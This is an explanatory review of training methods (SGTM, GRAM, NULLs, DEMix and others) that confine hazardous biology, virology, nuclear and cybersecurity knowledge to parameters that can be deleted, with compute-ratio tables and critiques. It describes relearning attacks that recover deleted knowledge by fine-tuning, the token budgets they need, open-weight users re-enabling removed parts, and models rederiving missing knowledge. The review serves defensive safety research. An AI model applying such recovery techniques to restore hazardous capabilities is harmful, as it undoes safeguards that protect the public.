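Deleting the removable parameters initially raised loss slightly more on ordinary web pages than on virology. Virology showed the larger increase only after the model was retrained for 32 steps on web pages and then 20 steps on two virology documents. Loss on virology ended 0.18 nats above its starting point, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 17% lower, while loss on ordinary text ended only 0.03 nats above. Cloud and colleagues take this as evidence of successful localization. However, some of the gap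 may reflect weaker retraining on virology, because the web pages were much more varied than two documents repeated many times.

These figures also compare the model only with itself before deletion, so they leave out any harm from routing during training. Shilov and colleagues later measured that harm by running the 2024 method on Wikipedia. The resulting model's final losses on both biology and other text roughly matched those of a model trained on filtered data a fifth of the way through its training, so a developer using the method would have wasted most of the computing power.

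### Selective GradienT Masking

Shilov and colleagues call their improved version Selective GradienT Masking, or SGTM. Their main model has 254 million parameters in 16 layers, and each layer has 32 attention heads and 4,096 feed-forward neurons. They reserve one head and 64 neurons per layer for biology, which works out to about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model. The reserved part includes some of the attention mechanism, unlike a removable expert. The embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers, count as part of the general model.

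The training text falls into three groups, which the model handles differently:

| Text | Reserved parameters while predicting | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | On | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. They don't need any repair step.

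The unlabelled group is by far the largest. In the Wikipedia experiment, it contains a random 90% of the articles outside biology, and only the remaining 10% are treated as confidently harmless. This split means a developer needs reliable labels for only a small sample of the harmless text. It also means the reserved parameters are on for most medical and chemical articles, so those articles can change them.

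### Two filters and one masked model

The experiment used 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues labeled each article with its highest-scoring topic from Wikipedia's own classifier, which covers 64 topics. Biology accounted for 3.7% of the tokens. They set aside articles to test the model on biology, adjacent knowledge (medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment), and general knowledge (culture, geography, history and society). None of the three tests covered mathematics, physics or computing, so the results do not show whether the model lost knowledge of technical subjects outside the life sciences.

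The paper compares SGTM with two filters. The weak filter discards the biology articles. The strict filter also discards all articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, because they contain a good deal of biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data were trained on more of the remaining text.

Shilov and colleagues report each result as a percentage of compute lost relative to the ordinary model. As compute ratios, their results are:

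| Model | Biology | Adjacent knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM, after deletion | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The ratios depend on power laws fitted to four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million parameters. For example, if loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.1, a ratio of 0.62 would mean a loss about 5% above the ordinary model's, and a ratio of 0.33 would mean a loss about 12% above it.

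The strict filter is a poor trade-off. Removing medicine, chemistry and earth science from the training data lowers the biology ratio only from 0.05 to 0.04, but it lowers the ratio on adjacent knowledge from 0.93 to 0.33. That loss would affect a hospital or a chemistry department much more than the small drop in biology would affect an attacker. The general score doesn't reflect the loss, and is in fact highest for the strictly filtered model, because that model trained on more history and geography in place of chemistry.

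SGTM removes more biology than either filter and loses less adjacent knowledge than the strict one. But its ratio of 0.62 is still a substantial loss, much worse than the weak filter's 0.93. The weakly filtered model shows roughly what medicine and chemistry lose when the biology articles are missing. Most of SGTM's additional loss comes from the method, but probably not all of it. Medical articles teach some biology, which the weakly filtered model keeps and SGTM partly deletes. Losing that biology would make medical text harder to predict under any method. Shilov and colleagues expect that a perfect biology filter would also damage adjacent subjects more than their weak one did.

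### Comparing models that are equally good at everything else

A model can score badly on biology because it is worse overall. To rule this out, Shilov and colleagues saved each model at regular intervals during training and plotted its biology loss against its general loss. SGTM had the highest biology loss at any level of general loss. It also had the highest biology loss at any level of loss on adjacent knowledge, and in that comparison the weak filter had a higher biology loss than the strict one.

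A medical article on antibiotics might explain in passing how bacteria divide. The weak filter keeps the article, so the model learns about both antibiotics and bacteria, while the strict filter discards it and the model learns about neither. Under SGTM, the model trains on the article with its biology neurons active. Ideally, what it learns about bacteria goes mostly into those neurons and what it learns about dosage goes elsewhere, so deleting the neurons removes most of the biology and keeps the medicine. The table suggests that this sorting works in part, because the SGTM model retains more medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model, and less biology.

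Comparing the models at equal general loss leaves out the extra training SGTM needs to reach that loss. Relative to an ordinary model, SGTM loses the equivalent of about 5% of its training compute on general knowledge (the paper also gives the figure as 6%). The gap is wider relative to a filtered model, which is the relevant comparison for a developer choosing between SGTM and filtering. The weakly filtered model roughly matched SGTM's final general loss after 8,500 of its 9,689 training steps, and the strictly filtered one after 8,000, so filtering would have saved about 12–17% of the training steps.

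Part of that advantage may be an artifact of the experiment. Shilov and colleagues attribute the filters' gains to the extra general text that replaced the discarded articles. But discarding 3.7% of the tokens makes room for only about 4% more of everything else, and the weak filter gained 10%. The freed parameters may account for some of the difference, or the fitted curves may be off by a few points. If the curves are off, SGTM's 5% penalty is equally uncertain.

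The pattern also held outside biology, when the researchers repeated the experiment with military and warfare articles as the target and history, biography and transportation as the adjacent subjects. At equal loss on other text, SGTM again removed more of the target than either filter, but it ended with a higher loss on that text.

### Absorption, and what happens when labels are wrong

SGTM's advantage depends on absorption, a model's tendency to learn unlabelled target text in the reserved parameters. Cloud and colleagues found an early sign of absorption when they routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

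They also found that absorption fails in DEMix, an older method that gives each layer one expert for general text and another for the target, and uses only one of the two on any given text. When some woodland stories lacked labels, deleting the target expert removed nothing. The general expert had processed the unlabelled stories and learned about forests from them, because the target expert was never active alongside it. The same problem could affect a mixture-of-experts model, because a target expert can absorb unlabelled virology only if the router picks it for that text.

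Measuring absorption requires knowing exactly which text lacks a label, and nobody knows that about Wikipedia, so Shilov and colleagues built a corpus where they did. They had a Claude model translate a large set of children's stories into Spanish. They then trained 64-million-parameter models on both languages, with Spanish as the target domain and the labels hidden on a chosen share of the Spanish stories.

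The filtered model quickly learned some Spanish even when the filter missed only a small share of the Spanish stories. SGTM's Spanish loss fell much more slowly as that share grew. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabelled, its Spanish loss ended close to that of a model trained with a perfect filter. Its English was only about as good as that of the model with the 99% filter after 80% of its training.

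To put a number on what slips through, the researchers defined leakage as

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{target tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled target tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever gets past. In one SGTM run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled. After the removable parameters were deleted, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 until more than 40% of the labels were missing.

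Larger models leaked less. If that trend continued, it would be a strong argument for SGTM, since filters may become less reliable as models grow. But it was measured only in models with 8 to 64 million parameters. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, whereas biology shares much of its vocabulary with medicine.

Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when a classifier marks harmless text as hazardous. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error together. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at most error rates, and its lead was largest when the classifier caught 40–80% of the target text. Filtering matched it only when the classifier caught everything. SGTM models were nearly always worse at English than filtered ones, and the gap was widest when the classifier was accurate. SGTM therefore makes much more sense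 for a developer with a mediocre classifier than for one with an excellent classifier, who would gain little in removal and lose the most English ability. Roland and colleagues later tested separate modules under partial labelling too.

When Shilov and colleagues turned all masking off, Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved parameters and English stories mainly changed the general ones, as expected under absorption. However, the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, which is hard to explain given such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they leave the question open.

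Absorption probably also harms adjacent knowledge. The model trained on nine in ten medical articles with the biology neurons on. Features in those neurons that help to predict biology also help to predict medicine, so the rest of the model is less likely to learn them, and deleting the neurons removes them. If so, absorption makes SGTM tolerant of missing labels but also contributes to its 0.62 on adjacent knowledge. Turning the biology neurons off for more of the medical and chemical text might protect those subjects, but it would also let the general parameters learn more of the biology in that text.

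### How much of the biology came back

Shilov and colleagues first checked whether a few badly mispredicted tokens were inflating SGTM's average biology loss, and found instead that its losses were moderately higher across biology tokens in general.

For the relearning test, which was harder, the researchers trained all of each model's parameters on an equal mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched the ordinary model's.

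| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

To restore what SGTM removed, an attacker would need the equivalent of two-thirds of the Wikipedia corpus's biology text, which totaled about 137 million tokens. That is close to teaching the model the subject from scratch, whereas RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge.

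SGTM started this test with worse general ability than the filtered models, which might have slowed its recovery. The researchers therefore repeated the test with partly trained filtered models that had the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. But its biology loss fell faster than that model's in the early steps, which Shilov and colleagues interpreted as a sign that deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

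### The copy for vetted users

With its biology parameters still in place, the version that did so well after deletion had a compute ratio of only 0.15 on biology, meaning it had learned the subject about as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. That is better than the 0.05 of a model that never saw a biology article, but it would still be a poor model for a biologist with special access. The main figures don't show this weakness because they describe only the model after deletion.

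The cause seems to be the strictness of the masking. The reserved part is small, and biology articles could change nothing else, not even the embeddings that represent technical words. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version with 256 reserved neurons per layer, in which biology text could also change the embeddings and the part of each feed-forward block that writes its output. The compute ratios on biology were:

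| Version | Full model | Excised model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict masking | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Looser masking | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Before deletion, the looser version was also close to the ordinary model on other subjects, with ratios of 0.97 on adjacent knowledge and 1.01 on general knowledge.

However, it removed less biology than the weak filter, which left only 0.05. In these experiments, a developer could not get both thorough removal and a useful model for biologists. Shilov and colleagues present the looser settings as early findings, and a better compromise may exist. The result still weakens the case for SGTM as a way to get two good models from one training run.

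### From Wikipedia biology to weapons

Shilov and colleagues tested only small models and measured only loss. A higher loss on biology articles means the model predicts them less well, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model would fail to help someone with a dangerous task or would give a medical student worse answers. They also used dense models and applied the masking from the start of training, so their experiments don't show how a learned router would behave or whether the masking would work on a finished model.

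Biology is a much broader target than virology or weapons work, and its 3.7% share of the text is probably larger than that of any truly hazardous subject. A narrower target might preserve more medical knowledge, but it would also supply fewer labelled examples for building the features that absorption needs.

Some of these gaps remain for the successor method, which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the method, acknowledges that the team hasn't tested it at the scale of leading models or applied it to any Claude model, and that its evaluations also measure prediction instead of performance on real tasks.

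The figure of 0.62 is hard to interpret for chemistry because it is an average over medicine, chemistry and earth science, and chemistry could have done much better or much worse than the other two. The removable parameters were also reserved for biology, and general chemistry might lose more if a developer reserved parameters for chemical weapons.

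## Separate modules for virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity

Strict SGTM gave biologists a poor model because training on biology articles could change so little of it. Its successor, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), lets the rest of the model learn from hazardous text some of the time. GRAM also handles several subjects at once, so a virology laboratory and a computer security firm could use different versions of the same trained model.

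### One core and a module for each subject

Roland and colleagues start from an ordinary dense model. Each layer keeps its usual feed-forward block, which they call the core, and gains one small module per subject. The core is always on, and each module can be switched on or off.

An earlier version of the work used the name gradient-routed mixture-of-experts, or GR-MoE, but GRAM has no learned router to pick modules for each token. During training, the label on the text determines which modules are on, and afterwards the developer chooses. No router can send virology text to the wrong module, but the developer has to decide which modules a user may have before the model reads the request. The attention mechanism and the embeddings belong to the core, so GRAM, unlike SGTM, reserves no attention heads for a subject.

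Each training batch contains either general text or text on one subject. On a subject batch, the core and the matching module make predictions together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the core only with a set probability, called auxiliary spread. On a general batch, training always updates the core. With a second probability, called core robustness, one randomly chosen module is also switched on and updated.

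Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest case, in which the general parameters (the core) stay frozen whenever the model trains on virology. In the main experiments, however, about 50% of virology batches changed the core. About 20% of general batches also ran through a module, or about 5% for each of the four modules.

Raising auxiliary spread gives vetted users a better model, because the large core can help store the subject, but more of the subject then remains in the core after the module is deleted. Core robustness protects general ability regardless of which modules a user's version includes. If it is too low, an active module disrupts predictions on general text it was never trained on, and if it is too high, the core comes to depend on the modules.

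### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on 2 million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics got modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 served as general text. For comparison, the researchers trained five filtered models of about the same size (26 million parameters), one on the general topics alone and four on the general topics plus one special topic each.

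GRAM's compute ratio on general stories averaged 0.94 over the five configurations, compared with 0.96 for filtering. A ratio of 0.94 is equivalent to stopping the training run 6% early, which would raise the loss by only about 0.6% if loss fell with compute to the power −0.1.

Filtering also loses 4%, so GRAM loses only two points more, and the margin of error on GRAM's score alone is about three points. Deleting the modules did not reduce performance on general stories. Roland and colleagues report a score of 0.940 with all four modules deleted, and between 0.934 and 0.939 with one module on.

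On the special topics, GRAM scored 0.95 with the topic's module and 0.77 without it, while filtering scored 0.96 when the topic was kept and 0.78 when it was removed. The scores on removed topics are high because a model can learn most of what it needs from the other stories. A filtered model trained without stories about bygone eras still scored 0.90 on them, while one trained without stories about deadlines scored only 0.64 on those. How much knowledge a developer can remove by leaving text out depends heavily on how much the remaining text overlaps with it.

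Roland and colleagues also varied the two probabilities. The two extremes of auxiliary spread gave these compute ratios:

| Subject batches that change the core | General topics | Kept topics | Deleted topics | Deleted topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Vetted users lose 12% of the training effort on their own subject if the core never learns from subject text. But if the core always learns from it, deleting the module achieves little, and a short relearning test restores nearly all the deleted knowledge. Roland and colleagues recommend intermediate values, from 0.3 to 0.5.

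With core robustness at zero, the model scored 0.98 on general stories after deletion but 0.87 with a module on, so vetted users would have had the worse general model. With core robustness between 0.4 and 0.8, both versions scored about 0.93. When a module was on for every general batch, the score after deletion fell to 0.79, because the core had come to depend on the modules.

The number of topics mattered less. Roland and colleagues increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 while keeping the special topics at 20% of the training text. General performance stayed near 0.88, which was lower than in the first experiment, probably because the special topics took up more of the training. Deleted topics scored between 0.65 and 0.74, and the scores rose somewhat as each module had less text to learn from.

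### Four subjects in an 800-million-parameter model

The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text: 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion of computer code and 160 million from scientific papers. The four target domains were virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The general papers went through the same processing as the papers on the target domains. Otherwise, a model might have seemed to lose its knowledge of nuclear physics when it had only lost its knowledge of how academic papers are laid out.

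Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods. For low-rank adapters, or LoRA, they trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small removable add-on for each subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a finished model as uncertain as possible about text on the removed subject. The relearning test used about 1.3% of each subject's training text. These are the average compute ratios over five configurations, one with every subject removed and four with a single subject kept:

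| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

On general text, GRAM lost about 4% of the training effort compared with an ordinary model, and three points compared with filtering. The margins of error are four or five points, so this experiment alone can't establish that GRAM does worse than filtering.

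GRAM's score on kept subjects is a large improvement for vetted users. It reached 0.97 while removing about as much knowledge as filtering did, whereas SGTM's full model scored at most 0.70 on biology. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because the subjects and training text differ, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap.

GRAM's lead over filtering on kept subjects is harder to interpret. Roland and colleagues suggest that a GRAM model benefits from training on all four subjects, while each filtered model is trained on at most one. But they also sampled GRAM's subject text at three times its share of the data, or four times for Lisp, and this extra training probably accounts for some of the lead.

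MaxEnt appeared to perform best on the removed subjects until the relearning test, when its score nearly doubled. GRAM resisted relearning much better, recovering nine points, slightly more than the five recovered with filtering.

Scores on removed subjects average 0.54 but vary widely. When the model kept only its virology module, it scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. If each subject scores about the same whichever other module is on, virology must have scored about 0.69 when removed to produce that average. By that estimate, a model without its virology module predicts virology papers about as well as an ordinary model 69% of the way through training. Lisp, the only subject that isn't hazardous, lowers the average considerably, which makes removal look more effective than it is for the hazardous subjects.

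GRAM's results are close to those of filtering here, but filtering itself seems to have removed only a modest part of the model's knowledge of the three hazardous subjects. One likely reason is that text is labelled by its source. A web page that explains how viruses replicate counts as general text, so the core learns from it. The ordinary model had also seen little specialist text on each subject, so filtering had little specialist knowledge to remove. The abstract of the earlier version, which had biology in place of virology, reports a lower figure for removed subjects, 30%, but the method also changed between versions.

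### No separate score for general biology

Roland and colleagues report one score for general text and one for each target domain. Neither the paper nor its appendices include a separate score for adjacent fields, so the experiments don't show how deleting the virology module affects the model's knowledge of immunology or bacterial genetics.

The general score can't show whether deletion harms a particular subject, because it averages over text that is mostly web pages. Suppose 2% of that text concerned biology, and deletion raised the loss on the biology text by 5%. The average loss would rise by only 0.1%, and the compute ratio would fall from 1 to about 0.99 if loss followed the same power law as before. SGTM's result on adjacent subjects makes such a loss a realistic possibility.

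An illustration in the appendices uses one sentence each from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, with every token shaded by how much worse the model predicts it than an ordinary model does. In the virology sentence, about a dormant herpes virus, loss rises on "latency", "expression" and "viral" and hardly changes on function words. Roland and colleagues conclude that the damage falls on specialist terms. But they chose the sentences to illustrate the effect, and gene expression is a topic in any introductory molecular biology course. The illustration doesn't show whether the model can still explain gene expression outside virology.

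The cybersecurity text included papers on networking and operating systems, so deleting that module removes, by design, some computer science that ordinary programmers need.

Researchers could test this directly with few resources by holding back biology papers outside virology and scoring the same model on them with the virology module on and off. They could then repeat the test with a filtered model to see how much of the loss came from the missing text.

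### Larger models

The researchers then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for the larger ones. Every score comes from a configuration that kept virology and removed the other three subjects. In each cell, filtering comes first and GRAM second:

| Parameters | General text | Virology (kept) | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after relearning |
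|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.70 | 1.05 / 1.09 |
| 400 million | 0.94 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| 2 billion | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 1.02 | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.47 / 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.98 / 0.96 | 1.01 / 1.51 | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.45 / 0.45 |

GRAM trailed filtering on general text by about one to three points at all seven model sizes. A gap that consistent is probably real, even though the researchers trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes. The gap didn't grow steadily with model size, which is encouraging for using GRAM in much larger models.

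Removal appears to work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues suspect that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language skills, which it can also learn from general text, while a larger model learns more that is specific to the subject, so removal takes more away. But the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer worried about what a model can do for an attacker should care about that absolute performance.

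The improvement on the relearning test also has a simpler explanation. The attacker's budget stayed at half a million tokens per subject while the training text grew, so it fell from about a fifth of each subject's text for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest.

The score of 1.51 for virology at 5 billion parameters comes from a mismatch in the training settings. Training programs often add up the gradients from several small batches before updating the parameters once. In the smaller runs, the program selected which modules to update only once per group of batches, and GRAM's modules learned less than they should have, probably because general text diluted their updates. Roland and colleagues compensated by drawing subject text more often. For the largest model, they corrected the program so that each module received gradients only from the batches meant for it, but they kept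 the extra subject text. They expect a properly tuned run to match filtering on virology and do very slightly better on general text.

The corrected training procedure also changes the measured loss of general ability. At 200 million parameters, GRAM scored 0.94 on general text with the old procedure and 0.99 with the new one. An ordinary model trained with the old procedure scored 0.95, although nobody had removed anything from it. The baseline in the main experiments used the new procedure, so some of GRAM's apparent loss at the smaller sizes may come from the training procedure rather than from confining knowledge to modules. But this check used a single run per method, and Roland and colleagues expect the effect to be small at 800 million parameters.

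### Several modules at once

The main argument for GRAM over filtering is that one training run can provide a version of the model for every combination of permitted subjects. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, points out that *N* hazardous subjects give $2^N$ combinations, and that filtering needs a separate training run for each. Filtering would take 16 runs for four subjects and 32,768 for Nardo's list of 15 categories.

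This works only if the modules combine well, and GRAM never trained with all four subject modules on. When Roland and colleagues switched them all on in the 800-million-parameter model, virology scored 0.95, down from 0.99 with only its module on. Cybersecurity scored 0.95, nuclear physics 0.96 and Lisp 0.84. The adapters combined much less well, and virology fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

Roland and colleagues say that the capabilities "combine cleanly", which is fair for the subjects themselves. General text fell more, from 0.96 with only the virology module on to 0.90 with all four. The margins of error overlap, but a drop is plausible because general batches had trained with at most one module on. A vetted user with access to everything may therefore get a model that is worse at ordinary tasks than the public version. In that case, comparing only the excised model with the full one would make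 removing the modules look like a gain in capability on those tasks.

The count of $2^N$ also overstates the savings, because a developer needs only the combinations that customers ask for and can produce them without repeating the whole training run. Rathi and Radford proposed training a filtered model on the missing text, and the adapter results show that a version of this works well. With one adapter on, the model scored 0.98 on the kept subject, slightly above GRAM, with about the same total training compute. A customer who needed two subjects could get an adapter trained on both, though Roland and colleagues didn't test that. They warn that their setting favours adapters because each subject had so little text, and that adapters may lack the capacity for longer training.

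GRAM's four modules add 40% to the feed-forward parameters that the developer has to store, although only the modules that are on take part in the computation. The developer can also adjust a module's strength gradually. As Roland and colleagues raised the weight on a module's output from 0 to 1, the model's score on that module's subject rose steadily and its score on general text stayed flat.

### When half the labels are missing

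GRAM has a clearer advantage over filtering and adapters when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training text for 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM trained on it with the core and all the modules active, so that the relevant module could absorb its content. With every module deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. It also scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

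The lead shrank in the relearning test, where GRAM rose to 0.76 and filtering stayed at 0.85. Some of the knowledge that deletion seemed to have removed was evidently still easy to recover.

To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to cut each module from 10% of the width of an ordinary feed-forward block to 1.25%. They scored only the version with every module deleted, so it is unknown how well the full model would serve a virologist when half the labels are missing.

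The missing labels were also spread at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text, such as a hazardous method described in passing in a paper about something else. Absorption might work less well on text that doesn't resemble the labelled examples. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among their questions for future work.

### Removing one article out of six million

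GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which is practical for 20 subjects but not for millions. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) introduces models called NULLs, which treat each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate removable source.

Each layer of the billion-parameter model has 500 shared neurons that are always on and 8,000 "sink" neurons. A pseudo-random number generator uses each article's title to pick 100 sinks, and only those sinks are on for that article. There is no gradient masking. The model stores a fact that appears in only one article mainly in that article's sinks, because other articles rarely change them, while every article changes the shared neurons. It stores facts that recur across articles in the shared neurons.

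To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switch to the sinks of the article most similar to it. They then compare the probabilities the model gives to a correct answer and to plausible wrong ones. The model mostly lost facts found only in the removed article but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, and its results closely matched those of a model retrained without the article. Two unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as fast as the target facts.

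This is the kind of test of neighbouring knowledge that the GRAM experiments lack, and the result is good. General ability also held up, with an average of 56.0% on four benchmarks against 55.5% for a standard model of the same size. But both models were weak, scoring 53% and 51% on Winogrande, where guessing would score 50%.

NULLs spare neighbouring knowledge by keeping facts that appear in several articles in shared neurons. This would be a drawback for weapons knowledge, because a dangerous fact found in several articles would remain after the developer removed any one of those articles. The developer would have to define the whole hazardous subject as a single source before training. Ghosal and colleagues did this with the seven Harry Potter books. Switching off the books' sinks gave about the same results as never training on the books, and the model was equally slow to relearn them.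 But virology is much more closely connected to biology than the Harry Potter books are to the rest of the training text.

The shared pool is also a problem for open-weight models. Users could turn a hazardous article's sinks back on unless the developer had permanently set them to zero, but other articles use the same sinks. Each sink neuron serves about 75,000 articles (6 million × 100/8,000). Erasing one article's sinks would remove about 1.25% of any other article's sinks, which is probably tolerable. Erasing the sinks of 100 hazardous articles would destroy about $1-0.9875^{100}$, or 72%, of the pool, and much of the model's other knowledge with it. The experiments only switched sinks on and off, so they don't show how much damage permanent deletion would do.

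### Entangled subjects, further training and rederivation

Roland and colleagues accept that biology and virology may overlap too much for any method, including filtering, to separate them. Their experiment removed only a modest amount of virology and cybersecurity knowledge, which suggests that this limit may already matter.

They also haven't tested post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It could strengthen or weaken the separation between the core and the modules. For instance, if the core learned from virology questions then, some virology would end up outside its module. A developer might also have to post-train several versions separately, which would reduce the savings from a single pretraining run.

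GRAM would be complicated to build into a production system, and Anthropic isn't sure it will ever use the method in a Claude model. But in a July 2026 Anthropic statement, chief executive Dario Amodei mentioned this research as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer.

A more basic objection is that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. On the forum LessWrong, where Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also published their results, one commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could learn continually and rederive whatever they lacked. The reply was that the question applies equally to data filtering, and that both methods would still help. A model that had to read millions of tokens of virology before answering would need much more computing power, and the developer of a closed model could monitor that text and step in before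 the model produced dangerous instructions.

That is a good answer when the knowledge comes from outside the model and the model runs on the developer's servers. It is much weaker for open-weight models, where nobody monitors the prompts. Continual learning would also be harder to handle, because a model that updated its own parameters could regain a subject through ordinary use.

A model might also derive the missing steps from what it already knows, leaving no suspicious text in the prompt. How far it could get presumably depends on the subject. Virology rests heavily on experimental results, which a model can't obtain by reasoning alone. Finding a flaw in a program depends much more on general programming skill, which every version of the model keeps, so a cybersecurity module may be the easiest to do without. The GRAM experiments can't settle this, because a model that predicts security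 papers badly might still be able to find flaws in programs.

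## Experts trained on their own share of the data

GRAM adds modules to a dense model, but many large models are already divided into experts. If some of those experts contained knowledge of virology and little else, a developer could delete them before release.

Ordinary training doesn't produce experts that specialize by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped the opening tokens of 12,000 documents by the experts that a standard mixture-of-experts model used for them. The groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) tried removing subjects from an open model called OLMoE. They found no expert that specialized in any of 14 subjects, so for each subject they deleted the experts the router had used most. The biology score fell by 1.7 points when they did this for biology and by 6.7 points when they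 did it for law.

A developer who wants each expert to specialize in a subject therefore has to train for it, either by labelling the text and assigning each label to an expert or by changing the training so that the specialization develops on its own.

### One expert per collection of text

The labelled approach dates back at least to Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*. They replaced every feed-forward block with eight experts, one for each collection of text, such as medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, every token of a medical paper went to the medical expert, so the model needed no learned router. For text of unknown origin, they estimated how closely it resembled each collection and weighted the experts accordingly.

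They then switched off one expert at a time and compared the result with a model that had never trained on that collection. They measured perplexity, which is $e^{\text{loss}}$ and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

| Collection tested | Its expert on | Its expert off | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
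| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Switching off the medical expert raised the loss on medical papers by 0.41 nats, and leaving the papers out of training raised it by 0.57 nats. Switching off the expert therefore had about 70% of the effect of filtering out the papers. The remaining medical knowledge is presumably in the attention layers and embeddings, which were trained on all eight collections. For that reason, Gururangan and colleagues caution that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that it removes everything the model learned from the collection.

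The removal experiment has no figures for the other seven collections, so it can't show what else the model lost. Another result from the same paper suggests that knowledge of a virus isn't confined to the medical expert. When the researchers fed the model COVID-19 research papers, which it hadn't trained on as a collection, it drew on the medical expert and two news experts. Deleting only the medical expert would leave some of that knowledge in the news experts, but deleting all three would also remove a great deal of knowledge about ordinary news.

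The labels also affected the quality of the full model. At the largest size, a model that used only the matching expert predicted medical and computer science papers better than a dense model did, but worse on web pages, news and Reddit. Those three collections cover many subjects, and a dense model can apply what it learns from one to the others.

### Patel and Radford's medical experts

Krishna Patel, mentored by Alec Radford, who co-wrote the token-filtering study, used gradient masking to confine medical knowledge to designated experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The results are available only in Patel's funding proposal on Manifund. Part of the funding was for work during peer review at ICML, a machine-learning conference, so a paper evidently existed, but it does not seem to have been published.

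After Patel deleted the medical experts from a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the compute slowdown on medical text was about 250,000-fold. It fell to about 62,500-fold when Patel recalibrated the outputs for medical text, and this lower figure is probably the better guide to how much knowledge the model lost. If compute again grows with the square of model size, the lower figure corresponds to an ordinary model with about 5 million parameters, which would have almost no medical knowledge. Token filtering by Rathi and Radford reached a 7,000-fold slowdown.

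On everything other than medicine, deletion raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats. This can't be compared directly with the 250,000 figure, which is in different units. Suppose the loss on general text was 2.5 nats and scaled as compute to the power −0.1. An extra 0.02 nats would then be equivalent to losing about 8% of the training compute, or a 1.08-fold slowdown. This is still a very good result, but not obviously better than the general losses from SGTM and GRAM, which are in the same range.

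There are two more reasons for caution about the 0.02. Patel describes it as an increase after deletion, which suggests a comparison with the same model before deletion, so it may leave out harm from the training method. It is also an average over non-medical text, with no separate score for biology, the subject most likely to suffer. The proposal also doesn't include a score for the full model on medicine, so we can't tell whether a doctor with special access would get a good model or a mediocre one like SGTM's.

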